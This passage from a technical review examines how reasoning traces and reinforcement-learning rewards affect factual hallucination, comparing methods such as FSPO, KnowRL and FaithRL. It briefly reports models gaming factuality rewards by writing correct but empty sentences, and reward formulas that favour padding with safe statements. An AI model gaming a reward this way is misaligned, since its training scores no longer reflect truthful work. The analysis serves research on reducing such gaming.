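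These models do not write traces, so the experiments cannot show whether adding a trace would reduce the damage. A trace might connect a new fact to familiar ones, but it might also introduce several other unfamiliar facts. The results suggest checking which questions a model can already answer before fine-tuning it. The factual questions it always gets wrong may be the riskiest to include, although difficult problems are often valuable in mathematics.

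### Two ways to write the missing traces

A developer can have a model write a reasoning trace for each existing answer. Two papers from October 2026 do this without any human-written traces.

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trains an inverse model to write a reasoning trace when given a question and its answer. The original model, Qwen3-0.6B, first attempts many problems, and the inverse model learns to reproduce the traces of the correct attempts. At first the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a loss that trains it to assign higher probability to traces from correct attempts than to traces from wrong ones. The inverse model then writes one trace for each new question and answer. Korman keeps a trace only if the original model reaches the right answer when given the trace, and then fine-tunes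 the original model on the remaining traces.

Korman tested the inverse method on arithmetic after reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains. On hard Countdown problems, which the model had solved at most a quarter of the time, the method raised accuracy from 8% to 19%. Training on the model's own correct attempts gave 13%, and further reinforcement learning on the new problems gave 23%. With 32 attempts per problem, the inverse method solved 85% of the hard problems at least once, compared with 75% for training on correct attempts and 79% for further reinforcement learning.

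On GSM8K, accuracy on hard problems rose from 7% to 15%, only 2 points more than with the model's own correct attempts. Accuracy on all problems fell from 82% to 76% when the model trained only on inverse traces. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, so it reveals much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. A factual answer such as "Uruguay" reveals no steps, so the larger gain on Countdown seems unlikely to carry over to facts.

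*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) addresses the case where a commercial model provides an answer but hides its reasoning trace. A Qwen model learns to write traces from the questions and answers in 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, without seeing the original traces. It trains against a critic model, which learns to tell real traces from generated ones and also picks the best of several candidates. An OpenAI model then judged how likely each trace was to be genuine. The average probability was 0.66 for real traces, 0.68 for generated ones and 0.82 for those the critic selected. These scores measure how closely the traces resemble Qwen's style, not whether they are correct.

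Wang then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples from each of several sources. The table shows accuracy in percent on two programming tests.

| Traces | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| TraceForge | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Trace Inversion, an earlier method | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7 | 6.6 |
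| TraceForge | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2 | 60.1 |

With Fable 5's answers held fixed, students trained on the generated traces scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than those trained on Fable 5's own traces. Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from a familiar style. But each result comes from one training run, and the scores were unstable during training. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% on HumanEval+ before recovering to 64.6%. A 3.7-point difference on that test is six problems.

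The sources made little difference on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reading. Wang ran those tests with reasoning turned off, so the results are little evidence about the traces. Wang also didn't train a student on the answers alone, a comparison that would show how much the generated traces add.

Korman's filter checks whether a trace leads to the right answer, and Wang's critic checks whether it resembles a trace from Qwen. Neither method checks whether the statements in a trace are true.

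## Does rewarding only the final answer reinforce false statements?

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward needs only questions and answers, but it makes every sentence in a rewarded rollout more probable, including false ones. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked false statements from rewarded rollouts in six models. After training, the models were about five percentage points more likely to choose these statements in a multiple-choice test, even though their answers to other questions had improved.

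### How hard the reward pushes

Suppose a share p of the rollouts in a group are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is then p. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the GRPO advantages as follows:

1. A right rollout is 1 − p above the mean, and a wrong one is p below it.
2. The variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
3. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a right rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

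| Right rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Some programs, and the derivation in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantages about 6% smaller in a group of eight.

A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so a right rollout gets 1 − p, where p is the fraction of rollouts that are right. This is 0.875 when one of eight is right and 0.125 when seven are, so a rare success is still reinforced seven times as strongly as a common one. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions compared with those in between.

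A false statement that has no effect on the answer, such as the wrong host country in trace B, appears in a right rollout with probability p and in a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its advantage averages zero. An outcome reward therefore doesn't favour irrelevant false statements as a group. It strengthens some and weakens others, depending on whether the answers they happen to accompany are right, and one lucky rollout on a hard question can strengthen a false statement considerably.

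### Following false statements through training

Atmakuru and Goyal trained four Qwen3 models and two Olmo models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. The questions came from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles. The models had to answer the QuALITY questions from memory after further pretraining on the texts. Each dataset had 3,609 training questions and 1,000 held-out questions. In the main runs, the models made one pass through the training questions.

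For each training question with both right and wrong rollouts, the researchers picked a right rollout at random. GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in it, checking QuALITY rollouts against the source text and TriviaQA rollouts by web search. It then turned the false statement into a multiple-choice question with three other options. For example, if a rollout placed Mount Everest in Arizona, the new question would ask where Mount Everest is, and the researchers would record whether the model picked Arizona.

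Recall is the share of these questions on which the model picks the false statement. The researchers measured it before training and at eight checkpoints during training. The memorisation score for a false statement h is

m(h) = average recall after the model trained on h − recall just before.

They calculated the same score for two comparison sets of statements. The control set came from traces for held-out questions, so it received no reward. The other set came from wrong rollouts on training questions, which had negative advantages. The table shows average scores in percentage points.

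| Model | QuALITY, right rollouts | QuALITY, controls | QuALITY, wrong rollouts | TriviaQA, right rollouts | TriviaQA, controls | TriviaQA, wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 3.19 | −0.70 | −3.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 3.71 | −0.76 | −2.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | −0.40 | 3.56 | 0.09 | −2.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | −1.30 | 3.77 | −0.23 | −2.55 |
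| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | −0.23 | 4.24 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | −0.86 | 5.58 | 0.14 | −1.69 |
| Average | 5.66 | 0.47 | −0.17 | 4.01 | −0.13 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, recall of false statements from right rollouts rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the controls. The statements from wrong rollouts are an even better comparison, because they come from the same training questions and differ mainly in the sign of the advantage. Their recall stayed about the same on QuALITY and fell on TriviaQA, as the mechanism predicts. (Two of the TriviaQA figures for wrong rollouts are the exact negatives of the same models' scores in another experiment, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

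Just before training on these false statements, the models already picked them 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Recall also drifted upwards for reasons other than training on these statements. For the false statements that Qwen3-4B wrote in the last eighth of its QuALITY training, recall rose from 65.4% to 76.2% before the model trained on them, and then to 80.0%. Recall of the control statements drifted similarly, so comparing the two sets removes most of this drift.

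The increase generally lasted through a second pass over the data. It was about the same size with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that estimates advantages with a separate model instead of comparing rollouts in a group.

False statements were common even in traces that led to correct answers. In 200 rollouts with correct answers from each model, 27% to 55% of sentences contained a false statement. On TriviaQA, that is three to five false sentences per rollout. The rollouts came from throughout training, so these rates cannot show whether traces became less accurate over time.

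### Retracted statements and hard questions

Models often state something false and then retract it, as in trace C. On TriviaQA, the average memorisation score was 3.8 for retracted statements and 3.9 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. One of the researchers checked the labels by hand and found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the "not retracted" labels were right. Errors at that rate would shrink any real difference by only about a fifth.

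The training formula suggests why retracting a false statement doesn't prevent it from being reinforced. The update raises the probability of "Brazil" given the text before it, and separately raises the probability of "No, that is wrong" given the text that includes "Brazil". Because the correction comes later, it doesn't affect the first increase. A model trained this way may learn to make the mistake and then correct it, which is harmless in a full trace but less so when the model answers directly.

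Memorisation was generally stronger for questions with fewer correct rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because the few correct rollouts get larger advantages, which fits the derivation above. But models probably also know less about the subjects of hard questions, which could make false statements about those subjects easier to learn. Separating these explanations would require varying the size of the advantage on the same questions.

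### Choosing "none of the above"

In another test, the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". After training on a false statement from a rollout with a correct final answer, models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. The largest drop was for Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY, from 41.6% to 24.0%. For the control statements, the average barely changed.

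A model that chooses "None of the above" claims that every listed option is false, which is often the correct answer here. This is different from saying "I don't know", although Atmakuru and Goyal describe the decline in these choices as a decline in abstention. For false statements from wrong rollouts, models chose the option about 8 points more often on average after training. So training changed which false statements the models rejected, but did not make them less willing to choose the option in general. Whether they would also say "I don't know" less often in free answers is untested.

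### Limits of the multiple-choice test

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model can pick a false statement from a list without ever writing it in an ordinary answer. In a sample of QuALITY questions, the true answer was never among the options, so a model that recognised the false statement had no true alternative to choose. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 included the true answer among the options. On those 39, true choices fell from 27 to 15 after one pass of training, while false choices rose from 8 to 14. This is more worrying than a rise in recall alone, but it comes from very few questions.

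The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the false statement when given the original question. This probability rose sharply after training on statements from right rollouts but did not rise comparably for the controls. This measure is a closer substitute for free answers, but it doesn't show how often a user would see the false statement.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) shows that asking a model a direct question can overestimate or underestimate how training on false content affects its later behaviour. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents, without reinforcement learning. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. In a game that depended on the same knowledge, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points compared with truthful training. In a case of underestimation,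 models trained on misleading posts about Australian bushfires generated claims that people had been arrested for arson, even when they did not reproduce the posts' inflated number of arrests.

### A penalty for changing too much

Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from a reference copy of itself, would prevent memorisation. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, define for whole texts as

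KL = average of log(π(s) / π₀(s)),

where s is a text written by the current model, π(s) is the probability the current model gives it, and π₀(s) is the probability the reference copy gives it. Training then maximises the reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

With β = 0.001, the average memorisation score on QuALITY fell only from 5.66 to 5.14. A penalty this weak can hardly stop a single false statement. If training raises the probability of "Brazil" at one position from 20% to 40% and reduces the alternatives in proportion, the divergence there is about 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.0001, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

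They tested only this penalty strength. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt used a penalty ten times as strong and still improved factual recall, but they did not measure memorisation.

### When the reward favours accurate traces

A false statement that makes a right answer less likely gets a negative push on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the corresponding result for whole traces. Let α be the probability that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β the same probability for a flawed trace (not the strength of the KL penalty), and c the share of traces that are sound. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

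sound traces: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed traces: −c(α − β) / σ.

If sound traces reach right answers more often than flawed ones, rewarding only the final answer makes sound traces more common. But flawed traces that reach the right answer get the same positive advantage as sound ones.

On SimpleQA Verified, Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with only true facts reached the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with a false fact. If a question had those two rates and equal numbers of each kind of trace, the accurate traces would get an average advantage of +0.16 and the others −0.16. But a trace with a false fact and a right answer would get +1.40. The real difference between the two kinds of trace on a single question is probably smaller, as their same-question comparison suggests.

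In mathematics, Wen and colleagues found that traces improved with training. They repeated an existing training recipe on Qwen2.5-32B and had another model judge the traces. Among responses with correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily from early in training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of its correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. Better mathematical reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better recall, since DAPO-Qwen-32B, the released model trained with that recipe, was less accurate than its base model on both factual tests in Yao and colleagues' comparison.

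An outcome reward can improve factual answers when the training questions are factual. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, training GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with an outcome reward raised its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% for fine-tuning on the original model's correct traces. Its score on Natural Questions also rose, from 30.7% to 34.9%. Yet the traces did not look consistently better, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. Better recall doesn't require better traces, since *Beyond Reasoning* reports improving it in models instructed to answer without written reasoning.

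### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng base their theoretical case against outcome rewards on three theorems about unstable updates, randomness and wrong answers that a model cannot unlearn. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, the version published at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, names the same three causes. The theorems describe real difficulties in learning from rare rewards, but they don't show that training makes false statements more likely.

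**High variance.** The first theorem concerns a basic form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each update by the reward of 1 or 0. If G is the size of the update for a right answer, the variance is

p(1 − p)G².

Li and Ng state that this becomes extremely high when p is small. For a fixed G, it actually becomes small, falling from 0.25G² at p = 0.5 to about 0.01G² at p = 0.01. What grows is the noise relative to the average update, which has size pG:

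√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p).

This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. The proof describes the variance as high "relative to its mean", so the underlying point is sound even though the theorem overstates it. Learning from rare successes takes many more samples, but noise alone doesn't favour false statements over true ones.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the average update for a question shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does. In their experiments with older models, this made learning very slow. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation, but only if the group contains a right answer. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain none and produce no update. When a group contains one right answer, that whole rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, including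 any false statements in it. This links rare successes to hallucination more directly than the theorem does.

According to the second theorem, a model must keep its outputs varied, which raises the risk of hallucination. Entropy measures this variety, and it is zero when the model always gives the same output. The proof concludes that entropy must stay above some minimum, but it starts by assuming that the model keeps at least a small probability on every output it hasn't tried, so it assumes the exploration it was supposed to derive. A model that always gives one correct output earns the maximum reward with zero entropy, so the reward does not require variety. Exploration does help a model find answers it doesn't yet give, but the variety could come from different wordings of true statements.

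The third theorem covers a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. It never earns a reward, so it is never updated. This holds exactly only if the wrong answer has a probability of 1. Language models give every possible token some probability, so in practice the model learns very slowly at first but can eventually learn faster. Razin and colleagues note that language models rarely produce nearly deterministic outputs. More commonly, a model gives various answers that all earn about the same low reward, which also leaves it with little to learn from.

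The third theorem can help explain why an existing false belief survives training, but not why a model would acquire a new one. Razin and colleagues found that brief supervised fine-tuning can restart learning. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

### Why errors seem to matter less in mathematics

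Student models that imitated incorrect mathematics traces lost little accuracy, whereas the models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment became more likely to pick false statements after training on them once. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The mathematics studies scored answers, and by that standard Atmakuru and Goyal's training also looks harmless. Over two passes, accuracy on held-out questions rose by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 points on TriviaQA. The mathematics studies did not test whether students would later pick their teacher's false equations from a list, so the students may have memorised errors that their scores did not reveal.

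Mathematics models trained with outcome rewards do write false steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes one such model giving right answers after invalid reasoning. In one case, the model writes several confused steps and then suddenly gives the correct x = 1003. Other traces contain errors that don't affect the answer, much like the wrong host country in trace B.

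A model can redo a calculation, but it has to remember a fact. If it has memorised a false claim about Mount Everest, it could therefore repeat that claim whenever someone asks about the mountain.

The training methods also differ, since the mathematics students imitated a teacher's errors, while these models were rewarded for false statements they had written themselves and often already favoured. Strengthening an existing false belief may be easier than teaching a new one. Another difference is that the mathematics students learned from traces with wrong answers, which an outcome reward would have discouraged, while the memorised false facts came from traces with right answers. Answer filtering would also have kept these right-answer traces, but nobody has yet run the same memorisation test on a model fine-tuned on them.

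## Does rewarding each step for being true reduce hallucination?

An outcome reward reinforces any false statement that accompanies a right answer, so several groups have tried rewarding individual statements for being true. Where they checked the reasoning, it usually became more accurate. The answers mostly improved only a point or two more than with an ordinary outcome reward, and other parts of the training sometimes explain much of that extra gain.

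### Step rewards began in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison, on a language task, of feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and school word problems from GSM8K. The table shows three of its training methods. For each method, a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) chose among 96 attempts, and human raters checked the reasoning traces behind correct answers.

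| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, no human-written traces | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written traces, then outcome reward | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written traces, then step reward | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The paper's summary contrasts the 12.4% with the 3.8% and concludes that accurate traces require feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitates it. But the 12.4% comes from a model that had never trained on human-written traces. When a model was trained on those traces first, an outcome reward did as well as a step reward. The rates are also uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough.

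A reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with the raters' step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so a correct answer is good evidence that the steps were correct. Reward models were also useful for abstention. When the best system could decline 30% of the questions, its answer error fell to 2.7%.

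Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to hard problems from the MATH dataset for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, so a solution with ten steps at 98% each would score 0.82. Picking the highest-scoring attempt at each problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, this method solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

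Lightman and colleagues used these scores only to choose among finished solutions. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment does not show how step rewards change a model's reasoning.

Later researchers looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one approach, Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. This method would work poorly for facts that don't affect the answer. "Brazil hosted the 1930 tournament" would get a high rating in trace B, because the model can still answer "Uruguay".

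### Valid inferences and true facts

A step in a mathematics solution is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, so a checker usually needs nothing else. Factual reasoning can also go wrong because a premise is false, and a checker needs a source to find that error. For example, "Brazil hosted the 1930 tournament, and the hosts won, so Brazil won" is a valid inference, but its first premise is false.

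*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined traces from ten models reasoning from supplied texts. In logic questions from standardised exams, at least 98% of the errors were faulty inferences. In questions that required linking facts from several passages, at least 97% involved mishandled evidence, such as invented facts or details attached to the wrong person. A checker trained only on mathematics has therefore been trained on few examples of mishandled evidence.

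Mathematics labels also differ in how they handle the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. This suits calculations, where later steps inherit the error. But in trace B, the sentence after the mistake is true, so a factual reward has to judge each statement separately.

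### How FSPO scores a sentence

Li and Ng's step reward, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), adds the average of a trace's sentence scores (1, 0 or −1) to the answer reward. In their experiments, the model wrote eight rollouts per question, and HHEM-2.1, a verification model, scored each sentence against Wikipedia passages that came with the question. FSPO also adjusts the advantage of each sentence. If a rollout's advantage is A, a sentence with a score s of 1 or −1 gets an advantage of s × |A|, and a neutral sentence (score 0) keeps A.

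Suppose a group contains two rollouts of each kind shown in the table below. The right rollouts have sentence scores of −1, 1 and 1, so each gets a reward of 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. The wrong rollouts have scores of 1, 0 and −1, so each gets a reward of 0. The group's rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.67, which gives the right rollouts an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. An outcome reward alone would give the same advantages, before FSPO adjusts them for individual sentences.

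| Rollout | Text | Score | Outcome reward | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Brazil hosted the 1930 tournament. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| | Uruguay beat Argentina in the final. | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| | The final took place in Montevideo. | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| | Answer: Uruguay | – | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Uruguay met Argentina in the final. | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| | Let me recall the score. | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| | Argentina won 4–2. | −1 | −1 | −1 |
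| | Answer: Argentina | – | −1 | −1 |

FSPO flips the sign of the advantage for the false sentence in the rollout with the right answer and for the true sentence in the rollout with the wrong one. The size of the correction depends on the rollout's advantage, not on the sentence. In a rollout with an advantage of 0.1, the same false sentence gets only −0.1, and if all eight rollouts earn the same total reward, it gets 0. Li and Ng say that a supported or contradicted sentence always produces an update, but their formula gives no update in this last case.

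Averaging the scores also rewards the model for adding safe statements. A trace with one true and one false sentence averages 0, and adding two obvious truths raises the average to 0.5 without correcting the false sentence.

### FSPO's results

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with FSPO and about 8,000 mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO. The first three tests in the table cover facts, and the last two cover mathematics. Each cell shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

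| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but Li and Ng measured them against models they had not trained with reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole training run. The mathematics problems carried no factual reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning probably explains most of the improvement there.

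Li and Ng compared FSPO with two other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data. One used only the answer reward. The other added the sentence scores to the reward but, unlike FSPO, did not change the signs of the advantages. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval and MATH-500, which suggests that changing the signs matters. But they report this comparison only as curves, without final scores or repeated runs. FSPO's traces were about as long as those from plain GRPO and had a higher factuality score, presumably the same kind of score that the training rewards.

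Adding factual questions improved HaluEval accuracy up to 2,000 questions, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results. With 8,000, mathematics accuracy also fell.

Two other groups have since compared FSPO with plain GRPO. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each method on the same data. Averaged over HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, FSPO scored 1.2 points higher than GRPO for Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.3 lower for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.5 higher for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Plain GRPO itself improved these averages by 1.6, 4.9 and 5.8 points, respectively, so an outcome reward reduced hallucination on these tests. Ma and Hewitt's TriviaQA results would suggest this, since part of the training data was factual.

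In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models on questions with a supplied passage. Compared with GRPO, FSPO raised the share of answers that the passage supported by 8.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.7 for Qwen3-0.6B, but lowered it by 7.8 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. FSPO's answers were far more accurate than GRPO's for the distilled model and slightly less accurate for the other two. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had less reason than Li and Ng to tune FSPO well. Even so, their results suggest that FSPO's advantage over an outcome reward is much less reliable than the large gains in the table imply.

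### Facts from Wikipedia

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward a trace for the number of facts that Wikipedia supports. GPT-4o-mini splits the trace into separate facts, and another model checks each one against passages matched to the question. Leaving out a reward for the correct format, the total is

right answer: 2

wrong answer: −1 + min(supported facts / 15, 1).

A wrong answer with 15 supported facts therefore earns 0 instead of −1. This reward can't correct the false host country in trace B, because right answers earn 2 whatever their traces contain. Even for wrong answers, the formula counts supported facts and ignores false ones, so it may teach a model to state many facts without directly teaching it to avoid false ones.

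Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,798 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The full method raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 1.9% to 4.6% on SimpleQA, counting only the questions it attempted, and from 11.2% to 13.9% on a Chinese version of the test. But after the same fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with only the format reward reached 3.7% and 14.4%, so most of the gain evidently did not come from the factual reward.

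Surprisingly, the highest SimpleQA score, 6.2%, came from rewarding format and factuality but not correct answers. Without the initial fine-tuning, adding the factuality reward to the format and answer rewards lowered the score from 1.7% to 1.3%. These differences are hard to interpret because the scores are so low.

### A checker that restarts the trace

Nie and colleagues' own method, FaithRL, uses the same verification model as FSPO but also changes how the reasoning model generates rollouts. When this verifier finds the first sentence that the passage does not support, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the reasoning model continue again from there. If the new continuation gets a higher reward than the old one, training makes its tokens more likely relative to the old one's. The shared beginning gets the average of the two rewards.

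FaithRL also scores individual sentences, but only when the final answer is right. Supported sentences then get 1 and unsupported ones get −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole trace gets −1, including its true sentences. FaithRL would therefore penalize the true statement about the final in the wrong rollout above.

Nie and colleagues noticed that models learned to earn rewards by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. They reduced the reward when sentences kept repeating the substance of an earlier one, and added a separate penalty for repeated phrases.

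The traces clearly improved. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in traces with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judged these sentences, so the result does not depend on the checker used in training. Under plain GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers became better supported during training while its traces became worse.

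To see whether such false statements matter, the researchers had GPT-5.2 turn them into new questions designed to trigger the same mistake. The distilled model gave supported answers to 40.5% of these questions before training, only 44.5% after FSPO, 52.9% after GRPO and 65.5% after FaithRL. From every five questions, the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors, so ordinary questions would cause fewer failures.

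Removing parts of FaithRL shows that the sentence rewards were not the main cause of its success. Without the restarts, the distilled model's share of supported answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the 66.2% before training. Removing the penalty for repeated phrases lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 54.7%. Some of FaithRL's benefit must therefore come from stopping a small model from repeating itself. All of its main tests supply a passage, so they measure how well the model uses a given text rather than how well it recalls facts.

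### Agreement between rollouts

Hu and colleagues propose a method, SSC-GRPO, that needs no outside source. It targets errors in steps that the model can get right in isolation. The researchers took wrong answers to mathematics problems, had a stronger model find the step that caused each failure, and turned that step into a separate question. The original model answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly. Hu and colleagues call the errors "context-sensitive factual hallucinations", but their examples are calculations. In one, a model lists the proper divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284.

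The method compares each step with the other rollouts for the same question. The model in training judges whether each of them supports the step (1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Rollouts with right answers have a weight of 0.8 and those with wrong answers 0.2. The step's total then adjusts its share of the advantage A by a factor

w = 1 + 0.05 × z if A is positive, or 1 − 0.05 × z if A is negative,

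where z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's total exceeds the average for its rollout. The method also keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2.

This is a much gentler correction than FSPO's. In a correct rollout with an advantage of +1, a step two standard deviations below average still gets +0.9, so training reinforces it only slightly less than its neighbours. Hu and colleagues found that training collapsed when they removed the scaling and the limits.

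After training, the share of mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct got wrong through such errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Across seven tests, SSC-GRPO beat plain GRPO by 1.7 to 3.5 points on average. Much of that difference came from the AIME, where a few problems can change the score a lot. For Qwen3-4B-Base, solving five more problems on the 2025 AIME accounts for about two thirds of the difference.

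### Preferred reasoning moves

*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains on patterns of reasoning, without checking whether any statements are true. It starts from questions that Qwen3-8B answers correctly either with thinking or without it, but not both. The thinking trace is a good example if the model was right only with thinking, and a bad one if it was right only without. Other language models label each part of a trace with one or two of 15 reasoning moves, such as retrieving a fact, checking a result or backtracking. Training makes the good traces more probable and the bad ones less probable, giving more weight to sequences of moves that are more typical of good or bad traces than of traces in general.

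MR-ALIGN builds on KTO, an existing method for training on examples labelled good or bad. On NQ-Open, a test of factual recall, Qwen3-8B scored 34.1% before training, 35.5% with KTO and 37.3% with MR-ALIGN. After MR-ALIGN training, there were also fewer cases where the right answer appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer, or the reverse. Web search made a far larger difference, raising the untrained model's score from 34.1% to 62.8% on NQ-Open and from 4.5% to 66.4% on SimpleQA.

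Wang and colleagues developed MARGO from their comparison of Qwen3 with and without a reasoning trace. MARGO uses a similar signal in reinforcement learning, giving a lower relative advantage to reasoning that turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one.

The table compares each method with the closest available alternative. Three gains separated by commas are for three different models. Semicolons separate different tests of one model.

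| Method | Source of the signal | Measure | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO (test by Hu and colleagues) | Supplied passages | Average of HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA | GRPO | 1.2, −0.3, 0.5 |
| KnowRL | Wikipedia | TruthfulQA; SimpleQA; Chinese SimpleQA | Same training without the factual reward | 0.4; 0.5; 0.1 |
| FaithRL | Supplied passages | Answer accuracy on five reading tests | GRPO | 23.6, 1.4, 3.8 |
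| SSC-GRPO | Agreement between rollouts | Average of HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA | GRPO | 1.3, 1.3, 1.6 |
| MR-ALIGN | Types of reasoning move | NQ-Open; SciQ; SimpleQA | KTO | 1.9; 1.4; 0.4 |

The 23.6-point gain is exceptional partly because plain GRPO had made that model worse, lowering its accuracy from 44.9% to 38.7%.

### When the checker is wrong

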